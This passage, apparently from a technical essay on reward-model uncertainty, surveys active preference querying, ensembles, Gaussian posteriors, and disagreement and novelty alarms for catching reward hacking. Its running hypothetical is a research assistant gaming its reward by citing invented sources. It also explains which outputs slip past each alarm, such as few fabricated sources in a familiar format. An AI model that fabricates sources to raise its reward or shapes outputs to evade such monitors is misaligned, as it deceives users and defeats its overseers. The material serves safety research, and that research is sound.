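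Developers could still choose 48 of 60 questions by information gain and draw the other 12 at random from the current policy's responses. If 43% of pairs are mixed, the chance that all 12 miss the disagreement is about one in 800. Early in training, when only 2% of pairs are mixed, that chance is 79%, so the random questions need to continue throughout optimization.

### What narrow posteriors did in inverse reinforcement learning

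Studies of inverse reinforcement learning show that a narrow posterior can keep a learner from asking useful questions. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) tried the variational method of Chan and van der Schaar and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing demonstrations. They used Markov chains instead, but did not report measurements of the failure.

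In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared methods for inferring rewards on 100 random grid worlds, each with 64 cells, and gave every method five short demonstrations. A slow Markov chain method provided the reference posterior. The older variational method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells, compared with 89% for the reference. When each method then chose where up to 30 further demonstrations should start, the older variational method stopped improving after about ten.

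The older method ties the reward to a single estimate of each action's long-run value, which removes much of the uncertainty. Too strong a tie shrinks the posterior towards a point, and too weak a tie returns it to the prior. This is a more obvious cause of the method's poor uncertainty estimates than missed modes. The new method fits a Gaussian to the long-run values, including the correlations between them. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of cells, and demonstrations chosen using its posterior were nearly as useful as those chosen using the reference posterior.

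So a distribution with a single peak was enough to choose good demonstrations in these grid worlds, but it was less accurate about bad outcomes. The researchers also trained policies to do well in the worst 10% of cases under each method's posterior. In the worst 10% of cases under the reference posterior, the policy trained with the Gaussian scored 50 and the one trained with the reference scored 62, where 100 is the best possible return under the true reward.

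### Ensembles fine-tuned from one language model

The best-known negative result for language models comes from Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all its parameters on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries. The main model had 417 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

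Each time, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one to label, up to a total of 4,096. One rule picked the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most. Another chose a random member and picked the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. A third used a single model instead of the ensemble and picked the comparison whose outcome it predicted with the least confidence. None of these rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

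To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and compared the ensemble's disagreement on each comparison with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so answers given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. Good calibration therefore did not make the disagreement useful for choosing questions.

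A correlation of 0.36 is less bad than it sounds, because even perfect uncertainty estimates can't predict individual errors exactly. Small ensemble size explains at most part of the problem, since the correlation was still low with 42 members. A variance estimated from 42 members is typically off by about 22%, compared with about 100% for three members.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, which also limits how much the members can disagree. They recommend pretraining several models or building uncertainty into pretraining. They didn't test this explanation by comparing ensembles with different pretraining, but *Helping or Herding?* later found that reward models with different pretraining disagree more about the best response.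 Gleave and Irving also caution that they studied only summarization, where it may be hard to improve on random questions, and that results from choosing among existing pairs may understate the benefit of writing new ones.

### A one-mode method that worked well

Zhou and Biyik provide the strongest evidence that a posterior may not need several modes. They compared their Gaussian filter, which covers a 200-dimensional slice of parameter space, with ensembles of five networks, dropout, the Laplace approximation, and Markov chain sampling of the last layer. The 12 tasks used recorded behavior from simulated robots and mazes. They started each method with 8 labeled comparisons, had it choose 60 more, and then measured how well it predicted held-out labels.

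The filter clearly beat the ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and did about as well as last-layer sampling. It took 12 minutes in total, while last-layer sampling took 13 hours. In a smaller test, it predicted held-out labels better than even an ensemble of 150 networks, so its advantage over ensembles didn't come only from having more samples.

But the filter hardly benefited from choosing its questions. The researchers summarized each run by how quickly its predictions improved, then compared chosen questions with random ones:

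| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The filter did best mainly because it learned well from whatever questions it got. The ensembles benefited most from choosing their questions, perhaps because disagreement between separately trained networks revealed useful ones, or because their worse predictions left more room for improvement. The networks in these ensembles started from separate random initializations, while those in Gleave and Irving's ensembles shared a pretrained model and gained nothing from choosing. This fits Gleave and Irving's explanation of their result, although the tasks were also very different.

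Zhou and Biyik then trained policies with the learned rewards. All the methods produced similar policies, which performed about as well as policies trained with the true reward or slightly worse. This is encouraging for one-mode methods, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal the harm a missed mode can do.

For one thing, the policies optimized the mean of the sampled rewards without a penalty. In the research assistant example, the mean favors the unusual response with or without mode 2, so finding that mode wouldn't change the policy's choice. The policies also learned from a fixed collection of recorded behavior. The comparisons came from that collection, and the learned rewards scored only situations in it. A policy that generates new outputs can move into a disagreement region that such a collection doesn't contain.

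The labels in the main experiments came from a simulated annotator with a single reward function. With labels from many real people, no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a single Gaussian can't represent well. This problem differs from a missed mode, since people can disagree even when each person's posterior has only one peak. They also suggest that posteriors with several modes may need other methods, and they leave using their posterior against reward hacking to future work.

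### Asking about what the data left open

Developers can also look for gaps in the existing data and widen the posterior there before choosing questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this with robot arms. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but give little thought to how close it gets to people. The resulting posterior can be narrow but wrong about distance from people, and the first questions go towards correcting that error.

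Their method sorts the task's features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of relevance. It keeps the learned weights for features the demonstrator handled consistently, removes all information about the weights of neglected features, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The usual information-gain formula then favors questions about the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

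In simulations, the wider posterior improved the reward of the best-ranked movements by an average of 13% across 20 settings after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. The method also learned faster than a version that directed questions at the neglected features but kept the original posterior, so asking the right questions is not enough if the posterior is still too narrow to update well on the answers.

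In a study with 12 people, the wider posterior again led to better rewards, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on. The method received the correct list of neglected features in this study. In the simulations, where it had to infer the list, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature that the demonstrations had covered well.

The same idea could help the research assistant if the reward model's features include the number of invented sources, since the comparisons don't determine that feature's weight. Widening the uncertainty in the reward gap between the two responses from 2 ± 0.2 to 2 ± 4 would raise the question's information gain from 0.004 to about 0.5 bits. Developers could search for such features by checking which ones vary in the policy's outputs but hardly vary in the comparisons.

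### Setting an alarm on disagreement

An alarm can use the same standard deviation as the penalty. Suppose developers send an output to a person whenever the standard deviation of its reward is above 1. For the unusual response, the full posterior gives a standard deviation of about 3.2, which triggers the alarm, but the stuck sampler gives 0.2, which doesn't. For the familiar response, both give 0.1, so neither triggers it.

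A lower threshold might still make the stuck sampler useful for detection. An alarm at 0.15 would flag the unusual response and pass the familiar one. Detection only requires unfamiliar outputs to have a higher standard deviation than familiar ones, whereas a penalty also has to be large enough to change the policy's choice. False alarms also do less harm than mistaken penalties. The stuck sampler can't distinguish forty invented sources from forty genuine ones, so a penalty large enough to reject one response rejects both. An alarm sends both to a person, who can approve the one with genuine sources.

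This works only if familiar outputs all have similar uncertainty. If their standard deviations range from 0.05 to 0.3, a threshold of 0.15 flags many of them, and one of 0.3 misses the unusual response. The molecular experiments also showed that a single Langevin chain can greatly underestimate uncertainty outside its training data, so the standard deviation there may not rise enough to be flagged. Developers should set the threshold using outputs from before optimization and keep it fixed. If they instead flag the most uncertain 1% of recent outputs, they will miss most of the unusual responses once these make up 31% of the total.

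### Measuring novelty directly

Another kind of alarm measures how much an output differs from familiar ones, without asking whether reward functions disagree about it. One such method starts with a fixed network with random weights. A second network learns to predict the first one's output on familiar examples. It predicts well on similar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error indicates novelty:

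novelty(x, y) = ‖ prediction(x, y) − target(x, y) ‖²

Researchers originally used this signal to make agents curious by rewarding them for finding new situations. Yu and colleagues subtract it from the reward instead, so that the system avoids unfamiliar answers. They also replaced the random network with the early layers of the reward model, so that the second network learns to predict features that the reward model actually uses. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems when the system chose among 512 candidates:

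| Weight on novelty | Predicting the reward model's features | Predicting a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (novelty only) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The random network reduced reward hacking a little, but the reward model's features worked much better. A random network responds to all kinds of differences, including many that have no effect on the reward.

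The novelty signal also helped on other kinds of problems, but combining it with the reward was sometimes worse than using it alone. On varied reasoning tasks, choosing among 512 candidates by reward alone gave 1.7% accuracy. Combining reward and novelty gave 11.0%, while choosing the least novel answer and ignoring the reward gave 22.1%. The reward model was so unreliable on these tasks that it lowered accuracy even when its influence was reduced.

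Choosing the most typical answer works when typical answers are usually right. It would also stop the research assistant from ever giving an unusually thorough answer. A novelty signal measures unfamiliarity, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the reward, so disagreement and novelty fail on different responses. Suppose that the novelty signal's features capture the length and format of an answer but not whether its sources exist:

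| Response | Disagreement, full posterior | Disagreement, stuck sampler | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty invented sources | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Forty genuine sources | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm |
| Three invented sources in the usual format | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

The novelty signal flags the first response without any samples from mode 2. It misses the third because that response resembles those in the training data. The full posterior flags both because mode 2 penalizes invented sources, but it would miss an error that all its modes share.

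Developers also have to choose what counts as familiar. Yu and colleagues trained their predictor on responses sampled from the policy, as a substitute for the reward model's training data. If developers did this after optimization had made invented sources common, the predictor would learn to treat invented sources as familiar. Training it on the original comparisons, or on responses from the original policy, is safer.

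In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey focused on classifiers, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the two kinds of signal. They find that methods that train several full networks, and so capture differences between modes, give the strongest uncertainty estimates. But they also give some single-network methods top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They need much less compute than an ensemble, but they can't show which alternative rewards would fit the data.

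A simple novelty alarm can still help find the reward modes that the stuck sampler missed, because it supplies questions that the sampler would rank near the bottom. Suppose the alarm flags 5% of the original policy's outputs, including every response that cites an invented source, and those responses make up 1% of all outputs. If developers pair each flagged output with a familiar response, one question in five compares an invented-source response with a familiar one, compared with about one in fifty if they pair outputs at random.
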